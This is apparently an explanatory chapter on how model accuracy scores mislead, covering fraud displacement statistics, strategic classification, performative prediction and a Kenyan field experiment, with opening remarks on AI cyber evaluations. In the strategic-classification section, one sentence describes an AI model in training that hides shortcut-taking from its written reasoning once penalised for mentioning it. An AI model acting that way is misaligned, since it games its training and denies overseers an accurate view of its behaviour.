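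The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company, but it does show how quickly an estimate of attackers' abilities can go out of date. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that the institute had expected the harder test to hold "for a lot longer".

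Safeguards on the leading models may not keep such abilities away from criminals for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the AI Security Institute found that these models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. The institute cautions that this finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

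Breaking into a network is also a different task from getting a payment past a fraud model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the same model, found that the success rate in discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On the evaluation's evasion challenges, the two models were almost level, at 52% and 51%, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Neither test measures what it would cost to evade a bank's own model. But if an AI agent can search for disguises cheaply, the thief with only $50 to gain may find one worth the effort.

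## Fraud that moves to where the model is not looking

A thief who can't get a payment past the bank's model may try to steal the money another way. This is called displacement, where offenders respond to a control by moving to a place, method or victim it does not cover. Unlike the thieves in the previous section, who altered their payments until the model misclassified them, these thieves stop sending payments through the model.

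The model's held-out accuracy can remain correct while fraud moves elsewhere. The payments that still reach the model may look just like those in the test set, so a bank that retests it on last month's payments may get the same score. But that score now covers a smaller share of the fraud against the bank's customers.

### An example with two channels

Suppose the bank's model checks online payments but not transfers that customers order by telephone. Each month, thieves attempt 2,000 frauds online and 300 by telephone. The model catches 90% of the online frauds, and all the telephone frauds succeed. Each successful fraud costs $500. Then the thieves halve their online attempts and make 100 more a month by telephone.

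| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Online attempts | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Online attempts caught | 1,800 | 900 |
| Online losses | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Telephone attempts | 300 | 400 |
| Telephone losses | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Total losses | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The model's recall is 90% in both months. If there are 998,000 legitimate online payments each month and the model still flags 1% of them, its accuracy rises slightly, from 98.98% to 98.99%. Online losses have halved, but customers lose as much as before because thieves made 100 extra telephone attempts, each of which earns them as much as ten online attempts.

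More generally, the total loss is a sum over all channels c:

Total loss = Σ N_c · (1 − r_c) · v_c

where N_c is the number of attempts in a channel, r_c is the share that the bank stops and v_c is the average loss when an attempt succeeds. Testing the model estimates r_c for one channel. Offenders decide how many attempts to make in each channel and how much to try to steal.

Recall can improve even as losses grow. Suppose that skilled thieves make 400 of the original 2,000 online attempts and clumsy ones make the rest. The model catches 70% of the skilled thieves' attempts and 95% of the clumsy ones'. If the skilled thieves all switch to the telephone, recall rises from 90% to 95%, while total losses rise from $250,000 to $390,000. If the clumsy thieves leave instead, recall falls to 70%, although the model is no worse at catching either group.

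The displacement rate D measures how much of the saving offenders cancel out:

D = rise in losses elsewhere due to the control / fall in losses in the guarded channel due to the control

D is 1 in the table, which means full displacement. A control with a D below 1 reduces total losses, and one with a D above 1 increases them. Calculating D requires knowing what both losses would have been without the control, which nobody can observe. Online fraud, for example, may rise because people shop online more.

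### Counterfeit cards and online purchases

Criminals used to make fake payment cards by copying the data on a card's magnetic stripe, often with a device hidden in a cash machine. Chips made this much less useful, because a copied stripe does not reproduce the chip. But a stolen card number still works on many websites, where nobody inserts a card.

In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, attributes the long fall in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to chips in cards, first in the UK and then abroad. The table compares counterfeit card fraud with remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details online, by telephone or by post.

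| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card losses | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Counterfeit card cases | 108,597 | 18,477 |
| Remote purchase losses | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Remote purchase cases | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 |

Remote purchases made up 71% of card fraud losses in 2025 and counterfeit cards less than 1%, but these figures are weak evidence that fraud moved from counterfeit cards to remote purchases. When the data begin, eight years after counterfeiting started to fall, remote purchases already accounted for 70% of losses. Since then, remote purchase losses have fallen slightly. The number of remote purchase cases has grown by 1.76 million, about 20 times the fall in counterfeit cases, so most of the growth must have another explanation.

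The evidence that fraud moves between countries is more direct. UK Finance reports that criminals typically use counterfeit cards in countries that have not yet upgraded to chip and PIN, where the old method still works.

Displacement within card fraud also seems to have been incomplete, since card fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent between 2016 and 2025. This rate accounts for growth in card use, but not for the shift from shops to websites. Banks also introduced other defences over those years, so the fall can't be due to chips alone.

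### Strong authentication and tricked customers

In 2020 the EU began requiring strong customer authentication, which makes payers prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. It should stop a thief who has stolen only the password or the card number.

In their December 2025 joint report on payment fraud, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank found that strongly authenticated card payments were generally less prone to fraud (EBA, 2025). Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area (EEA), where the law doesn't require strong authentication. According to PwC Legal, cross-border payments outside the EEA accounted for 30% of card fraud by value in 2024.

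This is consistent with fraud moving towards less protected payments. But the comparison is between two groups of payments, not the same payments before and after the rule, and payments to distant sellers may always have been riskier.

The benefit was less clear for credit transfers, in which customers send money directly from their bank accounts. Here criminals often use authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which they trick the victim into making the payment. The victim uses their own phone and enters the right password, so a control designed to detect intruders does not flag the payment. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that manipulation of the payer was the main type of transfer fraud in nearly all the countries covered, and accounted for more than half of the value of that fraud.

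Fraud across the EEA rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Within that total, A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* puts fraudulent transfers at €2.5 billion, up 24%, and fraudulent card payments at €1.3 billion, up 4%. The EBA's separate figures for losses show the opposite pattern, with losses up 29% for cards and 16% for transfers, so it is unclear whether fraud moved from cards to transfers.

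The EBA also describes the overall fraud rate as stable, at around 0.002% of the value of all payments. If so, fraud may have grown only because payments did. But the rate could have risen by the same 17% as fraud without changing the rounded figure, since 0.0017% and 0.0020% both round to 0.002%. The data begin in 2022, after the authentication rule took effect, so they can't show what changed at that point.

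Newer national figures are mixed. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that fraudulent payments in Ireland rose by more than a quarter in 2025. Preliminary figures from Austria's central bank, the OeNB (2026), put fraud at €50.8 million in the first half of 2026, up from €45.2 million a year earlier but down from €70 million in the second half of 2025.

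### The British record

UK Finance separates unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, from authorised fraud, in which the victim does. It divides authorised fraud into two types. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor, but a criminal supplies different account details. In malicious payee fraud, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, but the goods, investment or romance are fake.

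| | Losses, 2020 | Losses, 2025 | Cases, 2020 | Cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £783.8m | £703.4m | 2,910,509 | 3,814,128 |
| Malicious redirection | £220.3m | £139.3m | 45,983 | 26,953 |
| Malicious payee | £200.5m | £437.2m | 108,631 | 221,117 |
| Total | £1,204.6m | £1,279.8m | 3,065,123 | 4,062,198 |

Unauthorised losses fell by £80 million and authorised losses rose by £156 million. If displacement caused the whole rise, the displacement rate was 1.9, meaning that each £1 of unauthorised fraud stopped led to £1.90 of authorised fraud. But authorised fraud was probably also growing for other reasons. Comparable figures for authorised fraud don't exist before 2020, so nobody can check its earlier trend.

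The shift from redirection to malicious payees fits what banks can detect. Many British banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. This can expose a false solicitor's account, but it doesn't help when the victim knows the payee's name and trusts them. Investment scams often start with small payments that look normal, and romance scams average 9.7 payments each. UK Finance warns that victims may take years to report such scams, so some of the 2025 losses come from scams that began earlier.

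Criminals also get around authentication in unauthorised fraud by talking victims into revealing one-time passcodes, which they use to make a purchase or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet. Even so, UK Finance credits authentication with reducing the average loss per case. The average loss to remote purchase fraud fell from £300 per case in 2016 to £132 in 2025, so criminals now have to defraud many more people to steal a similar amount.

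Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to authorised fraud continued to grow in the first half of 2026, rising by 22% to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million. Authorised fraud therefore made up 48% of losses, compared with 35% in 2020.

### How much fraud moved when banks had to refund victims

The best evidence on the size of displacement comes from a change in who pays for scams. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims of domestic APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost, which gives both a reason to improve their controls.

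The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The evaluation used data from 19 firms that handle 95% of transactions on Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers. After adjusting for the season, it estimated that monthly scam losses on the system were 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent, so a decline in payments can't explain the result.

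UK Finance's figures show authorised fraud rising over much the same period, mainly because they count a scam when the bank closes the claim. Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of the payment and, to make the periods comparable, included only those that victims reported within six months. Its estimate is therefore a poor guide to investment scams, which often take longer to be discovered.

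Some fraud probably moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. Scam losses on international payments from personal accounts rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, that increase offset 53% of the fall in losses on Faster Payments. The true share could be lower, because international scams may have grown anyway, or higher, because scammers may also have moved to kinds of fraud that this calculation leaves out. The rise and the fall are also measured over different dates, so 53% is a rough estimate.

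Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Adding this increase to the £39 million would be a mistake, because many of these payments went through Faster Payments and are already in its total, which still fell. Scam payments to exchanges had also been growing since early 2023, well before the rule began.

These results count against full displacement, at least for scams that come to light quickly. Frontier Economics also found the largest falls at the firms with the most fraud, which had the most to lose under the new rule. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52% to 94%. Part of the fall may be due to chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall back. The rule applied to every firm at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

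Banks may have caused some displacement themselves. Several told Frontier Economics that concentrating on APP scams had taken resources from controls on other kinds of fraud, although others said their investment had also helped against those.

### AI-generated impersonation

AI can make deception easier by writing persuasive messages and producing deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a person). This could encourage criminals to trick customers instead of breaking into their accounts. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write that criminals are using AI to run impersonation scams and deepfakes to open accounts. Scam attempts rose 62% in 2025 in BioCatch's data from nine British financial institutions, but the companies don't say how many involved AI.

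UK Finance's statistics have no category for AI, but they show falling losses from the scams in which a cloned voice would seem most useful. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, and cases fell from 29,406 to 6,016. Losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million. UK Finance thinks customer education and warnings during payment probably explain the fall in police and bank impersonation.

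Criminals may still be making considerable use of AI. UK Finance classifies scams by the story the victim believed, not by the tools used, so an AI-generated investment advert counts as an investment scam. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% in 2025. The consumer group Which? links the growth in authorised fraud to AI, but gives no figures that separate AI's effect from other causes. Frontier Economics also expects that AI has increased scams, but could not estimate by how much.

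### Fraud that the score leaves out

The British figures for 2025 resemble the two-channel example. Banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, up from 67p in 2024. This is a kind of recall, measured in money and covering all the banks' controls together. Total losses still rose by 4% that year, because authorised losses grew by £92 million and unauthorised losses fell by only £41 million. The 70p figure was accurate, but it covered only unauthorised fraud, which made up a smaller share of losses than in 2024.

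Refund figures have a similar gap. The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost to APP scams in the first 18 months of the rule, counting only claims within the rule's scope. Of about 438,300 claims, 301,500 qualified. Frontier Economics counted all confirmed domestic scam losses, including many outside the rule, and found that banks refunded 65%. If a scammer persuades a victim to send money abroad, neither percentage counts the loss.

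Sometimes the bank decides which payments a score covers. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025) notes that strongly authenticated transfers can have higher fraud rates than other transfers. The EBA and the European Central Bank think this is probably because banks apply authentication more consistently to large or risky payments. Someone who compared the two rates without knowing this might conclude that authentication causes fraud.

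A bank can detect some displacement by tracking losses across all its channels, including those without a model, and comparing them with the number and value of payments in each. It still won't see the thieves who move to another bank. Industry totals cover more, but they also depend on victims reporting the fraud, and in a survey cited by Frontier Economics, only half of APP scam victims had asked for their money back.

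## People and markets that respond to predictions

Thieves respond to a bank's fraud model because they want it to fail, but most people who respond to a model have other aims. Loan applicants want a lower interest rate, drivers want to get home sooner, and investors want to buy before prices rise. When they act on a prediction, or on what they know about how an organisation makes it, they change the data that the model will receive next.

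### Applicants who adapt to a decision rule

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants partly on how many bills they pay early, because early payers have repaid their loans more reliably. Applicants who find this out have a reason to pay more bills early, even if they have to borrow from a relative. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues analysed this kind of behaviour in *Strategic Classification* (2016), and researchers now call the problem by that name.

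As in the contest between spammers and filters, the bank moves first by choosing a rule, and the applicants respond to it. But the people who respond now include many whom the bank would be glad to lend to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe each applicant as choosing the features x′ that maximise

u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

Here x is the applicant's features before any response, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. The function u(x′, θ) is the resulting decision's value to the applicant, and c(x′, x) is the cost of changing x into x′.

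Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, use a version simple enough to solve by hand. Each extra unit of a behaviour is worth w to the applicant, and a change costs ½k(x′ − x)², so small changes are cheap and large ones are expensive. The applicant then chooses

x′ = x + w/k

If everyone has the same k, everyone's behaviour shifts by the same amount. With w = 2 and k = 2, someone who would naturally pay five bills early pays six, and someone who would naturally pay three pays four. The bank can subtract one from each person's count without losing accuracy. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) found the same in a simulation in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, although people still wasted effort on manipulation.

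The problem arises when applicants' costs differ. If the second applicant has a generous relative and a k of 0.5, they pay seven bills early and look like a safer borrower than the first.

The bank could try to predict the responses and choose the rule that does best after them. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can solve large cases in a practical amount of time. Hardt and colleagues also found an efficient method for certain kinds of cost, as Björkegren and colleagues note.

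Researchers usually assume that changing x, the features a model uses, doesn't change the true outcome. For example, borrowing from a relative to strengthen a loan application doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay the bank. The assumption fails when, for example, an exam leads students to learn the subject, because their higher scores then reflect real knowledge.

The general problem is much older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described what people now call Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a student's success partly from the number of books at home. A family that knows this can buy more books, whether or not anyone reads them.

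Governments face the same problem when they decide who qualifies for help. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. It also cites a Colombian programme in which local officials learned the eligibility formula. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

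An AI model in training can also respond to how it is measured. If its developers penalise it for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction can also change the outcome when nobody is trying to influence the prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that sends drivers leaving a concert down a quick side road, which then fills up and stops being quick. They use this case to show that the problem is broader than Goodhart's law, since the drivers aren't manipulating anything.

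Sometimes an organisation wants the prediction to change the outcome. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so they can help them. Suppose a model flags 100 students, of whom 70 would drop out without help. If the school's help keeps 30 of those 70 in school, the model's precision is 40% instead of 70%, and more effective help would make the model appear even worse.

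In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast could still come true.

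Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one prediction satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ). A pollster could therefore, in principle, allow for the voters who will switch to the leading candidate and publish an accurate figure.

Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning. They use a distribution map, written D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong that model is on a case z, which consists of an input and its correct outcome. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that follow from its own deployment:

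PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

A held-out test estimates a different quantity, because the developers collected the test data while an earlier model, φ, was in use:

E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(φ)

A new model's accuracy on data collected before its deployment equals its accuracy after deployment if nobody responds to the change of model. If people do respond, a larger test set collected before deployment only gives a more precise estimate of the pre-deployment accuracy.

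Perdomo and colleagues define two goals for a developer. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Retraining a stable model on new data just gives the same model again. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

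The developer compares candidates on one set of data to find a stable model, but finding an optimal model requires judging each candidate on the data that deploying it would produce.

Strategic classification is a special case in which D(θ) is the distribution of applicants after each has chosen x′. The performatively optimal model is then the best rule the bank could announce.

### When retraining settles down

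Organisations usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Suppose a company forecasts the average rise in house prices in a city over the next year. Without a forecast, prices would rise by an average of 10%. Once the company publishes a prediction of θ%, the average rise becomes (10 + εθ)%, where ε is the strength of the market's response.

Each year the company trains a new model on some of the latest sales and measures its mean squared error on the rest. The model is a single number, the predicted average. Individual houses vary around the true average with a variance of 9, so the lowest possible error for any single number is 9.

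| ε | Prediction | Average that follows | Held-out error | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 17.5 | 9 | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 9 | 10.6 |
| −1.2 | 10 | −2 | 9 | 153 |
| −1.2 | −2 | 12.4 | 9 | 216 |
| −1.2 | 12.4 | −4.88 | 9 | 308 |

When ε is 0.5, a forecast of rising prices attracts buyers and pushes prices up further. The predictions approach 20, which is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. When ε is −1.2, a forecast of rising prices leads so many owners to sell that prices fall. The company then forecasts a fall, owners hold on to their houses, and prices rise again. A stable forecast of about 4.5 exists, but retraining moves the predictions further from it every year.

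Every model in the table gets the best possible score, 9, on its own held-out test, so the company could not tell from this score whether its forecasts were improving or getting worse.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a theorem about when retraining converges. It depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much the data change when the model changes. For any two models θ and θ′, W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between their parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one would have to move the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
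- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its lowest point.
- β, the smoothness of the loss, limits how much its slope can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the distance that remains after k rounds:

‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k · ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖

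The proof tracks a change through one round of retraining. If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data change by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature γ, the next model changes by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each change is smaller than the one before.

For the squared error in the house-price example, β and γ are equal, so the threshold is 1. With ε at 0.5, the distance to the stable forecast halves each year, from 10 to 5 to 2.5. The theorem uses only the size of the response, so −1.2 counts as a sensitivity of 1.2, and the distance grows by 20% each year.

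Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. If the loss is linear, retraining can jump back and forth between two extreme models forever, however weak the response. If the response is sudden, a stable model may not exist. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then keeps alternating between predictions of 1 and 0.

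Above the threshold, the theorem no longer guarantees that retraining will succeed, although it may still do so in some cases. The guarantee also doesn't extend directly to deep neural networks, whose loss is usually not convex in their parameters. A company rarely knows ε before it has deployed several models and observed the results.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with three behaviours that people could manipulate, where half the population found manipulation ten times as hard as the other half did. They chose the numbers so that manipulation could do a lot of damage. The first model had a mean squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 in use. The second had errors of 1.90 and 1,491, and the third had 0.25 and 4,215. The models were still alternating after a thousand rounds. A model that allowed for people's responses from the start had a much higher training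 error, 7.27, but an error of only 6.86 in use.

### Why a stable model may not be the best one

In the house-price example with ε at 0.5, the stable forecast of 20 is also optimal, because it matches the average it produces and no forecast can do better. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal forecasts can differ, using a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same mathematics also describes a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

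Suppose half the applicants have a steady job (X = 1) and half do not (X = −1). The bank predicts that an applicant will repay with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μX is the difference that the job makes anyway and εθX is the effect of the prediction. With squared error as the loss,

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) and θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε)

Setting μ and ε both to 0.2 gives these results:

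| | Stable model (θ = 0.25) | Optimal model (θ = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job: predicted to repay | 75% | 83.3% |
| Steady job: actually repay | 75% | 76.7% |
| No steady job: predicted to repay | 25% | 16.7% |
| No steady job: actually repay | 25% | 23.3% |
| Error in use | 0.188 | 0.183 |
| Error on data from the stable model | 0.188 | 0.194 |

The optimal model's probabilities are wrong for both groups. It still has the lower error in use because its exaggerated predictions make people's behaviour easier to predict. A bank using the stable model would reject the optimal one if it tested both on its current data, where the optimal model's error is 0.194 and the stable model's is 0.188.

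"Optimal" refers only to the bank's prediction error. Under the optimal model, 76.7% of applicants without a steady job default, compared with 75% under the stable one. A bank that cared about its borrowers, or about the money it lost on them, might prefer the stable model even though it predicts less well.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting the current data better) from steering (pushing people towards behaviour that is easier for the model to predict). They compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never give its owner a reason to doubt it.

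The gap between stable and optimal models is small when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a strongly convex loss, the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit. Finding an optimal model is much harder than finding a stable one. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a developer can check that a model is stable using only the data from that model, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative.

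### Testing the theory on phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran what they believe is the first field experiment to train a model to anticipate manipulation and then test it on people with a reason to manipulate it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 indicators of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. The app imitated digital credit, small loans that lenders in Kenya grant based on how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them.

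The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment however they used their phones. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers compared the two kinds of week to estimate k, the cost of changing each behaviour. The last column of the table, calculated as 1/k, shows how many extra actions a week the model predicts if each one earns a cent.

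| Behaviour | Estimated k | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

People could easily send more texts, but getting others to call them was harder. Complicated measures, such as the average length of a call, hardly responded to payment. People who rated their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier to manipulate the measures than the rest did. When unexplained differences between people are also included, someone at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

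In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted, for example, that they had a high income or were intelligent. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two models. The standard one was LASSO, a linear method that drops less useful features. The "strategy-robust" one used the estimated costs to choose the rule that would predict best after people had responded. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator for their earnings.

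To predict income, the standard model added 0.625 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust model kept most of the weight on calls but subtracted only 0.107 cents per text, because people can easily change how many texts they send.

The next table gives the typical error in dollars, which is the difference between what the app paid and what it would have paid based on the person's true characteristics. The figures combine all the characteristics tested.

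| | Standard model | Strategy-robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

A developer who compared the two models on ordinary data would have picked the standard one, which did worse once people knew the formula.

Disclosing the formula increased the standard model's error by 23% and the robust model's error by 11%. Switching from a secret standard model to a disclosed robust one increased the error by 9.3%.

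These estimates changed as the researchers revised their analysis. The 2020 version gave 23% for the standard model and about 8% for the robust one. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) gave 17% and 6%. The 2026 appendix repeats the errors behind the current 23% and 9.3%. Both are still imprecise, with 95% ranges of roughly 11% to 35% and 1% to 18%.

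The experiment may exaggerate how much the robust method helps in general. According to the appendix, the researchers preferred to test characteristics for which the two methods gave clearly different formulas, and they acknowledge that this tends to favour cases sensitive to manipulation. The models were also weak, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

One check in the appendix leaves out participants whom the app had earlier paid for a behaviour in the formula. When the models were disclosed, the robust model still had a smaller error than the standard model ($4.11 against $4.68). But the standard model's error was larger when it was secret ($5.12) than when it was disclosed. The robust model's advantage under disclosure therefore looks more reliable than the 23% loss of accuracy from disclosure.

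### People don't respond as precisely as the theory assumes

In the simplest theory of strategic classification, everyone knows the rule and calculates the best response to it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, objected that this would produce sudden jumps in behaviour that are often absent from real data. If a bank required a score of 600, for example, everyone below 600 who could easily reach it would raise their score to exactly 600. They proposed a model in which people respond with some noise.

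The Kenyan results support the objection. When participants didn't know the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded. When they knew it, 75.4% were, but only 16.7% were both in the rewarded direction and statistically significant. Many people seem to have guessed wrong or not tried very hard.

Björkegren and colleagues' model allowed for differences in people's ability to manipulate, but it still greatly overestimated the damage from disclosing the standard formula. It predicted an error of $7.78, and the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust formula was close, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. The method was better at identifying formulas vulnerable to manipulation than at predicting how much manipulation would occur.

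When the researchers removed noise (unexplained differences between people) from their model, it predicted the performance of disclosed formulas no better than a model that assumed nobody would respond.

Asking people what others would do is cheaper than running an experiment but less reliable. The researchers asked 171 people, including some experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, using the implied costs to train a model greatly improved its simulated performance for one of the two characteristics tested and made little difference for the other.

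The convergence theorem doesn't require people to be rational, because its condition applies to the overall change in the data, whatever mix of calculation, habit and error produces it. It does assume that deploying the same model twice will produce the same data. But people who misunderstand a formula in January may understand it by June, perhaps after reading about it online, so the first months after deployment may give a misleading picture of how people will eventually respond.

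Repeated retraining can also work for a while and then produce worse models. Björkegren and colleagues used their estimated costs to simulate repeated retraining in Kenya. After about four rounds, the standard method did almost as well as the robust one, but then its performance declined. The decline was small when predicting income, but the model predicting intelligence eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

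### Markets that also change on their own

A company might try to avoid many rounds of retraining by estimating ε. In the converging house-price example, predictions of 10 and 15 led to averages of 15 and 17.5. The average rose by 2.5 when the prediction rose by 5, so ε is 0.5, and the company can calculate the stable forecast of 20 without more retraining.

This calculation works only if nothing else has changed. Suppose a new railway line adds 2 points to the second year's average, raising it to 19.5. The company would then estimate ε at 0.9 and the stable forecast at 60, although the true stable forecast would be 24.

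Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study settings that change both in response to the model and for outside reasons. They describe the data at time t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, P_t is the part that changes for other reasons, and α_t is the share of the data that comes from P_t. They proved that retraining can keep up with the moving stable model under a weaker condition than before:

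ε < γ / ((1 − α_min) · β)

where α_min is the smallest value of α_t over the period. The larger the share of the data that ignores the model, the more strongly the rest can respond without making retraining unstable.

In the house-price example with ε at −1.2, suppose a quarter of the sales always average 10%, whatever the forecast. The overall average becomes 10 − 0.9θ, and retraining gives forecasts of 10, 1, 9.1 and 1.81, which slowly approach 5.3 instead of diverging.

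But even when the data don't depend on the model, they can change too quickly for retraining to keep up. Lee and Zrnic show that the extra loss from retraining depends on how far the stable model moves over time, a kind of regret guarantee explained in a later section. In an extreme case, nobody responds to the forecast, but the average alternates between 0 and 20 each year. A company that trains on last year's sales will predict 20 when the average is 0 and 0 when it is 20, so it is always wrong by 20. A fixed forecast of 10 would be wrong by only 10. The retrained model would still pass its held-out test every year, with the same error of 9.

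## Ground truth that arrives late, changes or never arrives

The examples so far have assumed that the bank knows which payments were fraudulent. In practice, it relies on customers, who may take months to complain, and on investigators, who can check only a few payments a day. Wrong or missing labels distort the model's measured score even if neither the model nor the thieves' behavior changes.

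### Fraud that victims have not reported yet

A fraud model accepts or rejects a payment immediately, but the bank may not learn whether the decision was right until it has settled a dispute or finished an investigation. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts this delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. A companion paper, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period".

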